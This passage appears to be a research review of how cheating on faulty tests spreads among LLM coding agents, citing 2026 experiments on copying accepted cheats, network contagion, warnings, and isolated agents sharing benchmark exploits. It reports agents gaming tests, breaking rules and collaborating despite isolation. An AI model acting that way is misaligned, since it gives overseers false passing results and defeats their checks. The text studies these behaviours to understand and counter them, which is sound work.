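Approval made agents more likely to copy a cheat, but they often did so without it. In one experiment, 81 of 84 agents cheated when the instructions included the sentence about acceptance and the record labelled the cheat accepted. Removing the label reduced this to 74, and removing only the sentence reduced it to 68. In a separate experiment with neither, 54 of 84 cheated. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, but the cheat also gives them code that passes a test every honest program fails.

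Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid also had an AI reviewer judge each submission, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. In Hu and colleagues' formula, agents never see what the reviewer rejects. Vaid's reviewer changed only the label on rejected code, and Vaid did not test what would happen if that code were removed.

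Warnings worked best before a cheat was labelled as accepted. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted. When one of the six submissions in the record was an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas and goals that agents pass on by persuasion, likewise reports that these ideas and goals did not spread to agents that were explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

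### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest code without labels. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

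Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing others fail can also encourage cheating. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. But agents without a cheating neighbour also saw honest programs fail and rarely cheated, so failure alone is unlikely to explain the 44%.

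Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also linked to one another. The experiment had little power to detect such a difference. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found the opposite for claims about the weather, which reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones.

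The number of examples an agent needs may explain the contrast. Agents in the weather study usually adopted a claim only after several neighbours had endorsed it, and clusters supply repeated endorsements. One visible cheat could be enough for Vaid's agents, so a link to a new part of the network helped a cheat spread more than further copies within the same cluster did. The weather claims were also harder to remove than to establish. Once all the agents believed a claim, they kept believing it after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had helped spread it.

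No agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on the second problem in Vaid's networks, so cheating that spreads on one task may not spread on the next. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record was empty. Cheating seems to carry over mainly while the earlier exchange is still in the agent's context.

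The tasks also make it unusually easy for exploits to spread. No correct program can pass the faulty test, so u in the propagation factor is zero and every passing submission is a cheat. The rates therefore probably overstate how fast exploits would spread on tasks with honest solutions. Having an honest solution made a difference when Hu and colleagues asked an agent to combine four candidate programs, one of them from a trained source. If an honest coder's program had also passed, the final program almost never contained an exploit. If no honest program had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the early exit in 42.7% of cases.

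Most of Vaid's experiments began with a planted cheat, so they measure what happens after the first cheat better than how often one arises. In July 2026, without a planted cheat, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another shared ways to cheat a benchmark, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

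### Conflicting rankings of models

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on which models copy. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most susceptible targets and GPT-5.5 among the least. In Vaid's tests, all the OpenAI models copied accepted cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so its true rate of copying in that setting is probably below about 4%.

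No target model appeared in both studies, so the rankings may reflect differences between versions. Claude Opus 5, for example, copied the configuration file far less often than Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks differed too. Vaid's instructions prohibited cheating and offered a way to report a faulty test. Hu and colleagues' instructions to the targets did not prohibit cheating, and mentioned that the test program would automatically load any extra files. The exploits in that study interfered with the test program, whereas many of Vaid's agents wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

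GPT-5.5's low copying rate may mean that it failed to recognize an exploit or that it declined to use it, and it cheated more after its own code had failed. Vaid argues that difficulty is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's low copying rate, because the model identified and reported the fault every time.

Other research on rule-breaking suggests that such rankings depend on the setting. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to recommend suppliers under an environmental rule that made compliance expensive. When the prompt only mentioned the regulation, Kimi K2.5 complied in 93% of trials and Mistral Small in 72%. When the prompt described compliance as optional but added a large and likely fine, Kimi complied in 71% and Mistral in 100%.

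What happened to others also affected compliance there. Grok 4.1 Fast complied with a weakly enforced rule 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after reading that another company had been fined. News that another agent had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two of the 12 models. A model's resistance to copying in one experiment therefore poorly predicts its behavior under different instructions, with a different exploit or after seeing a different outcome.
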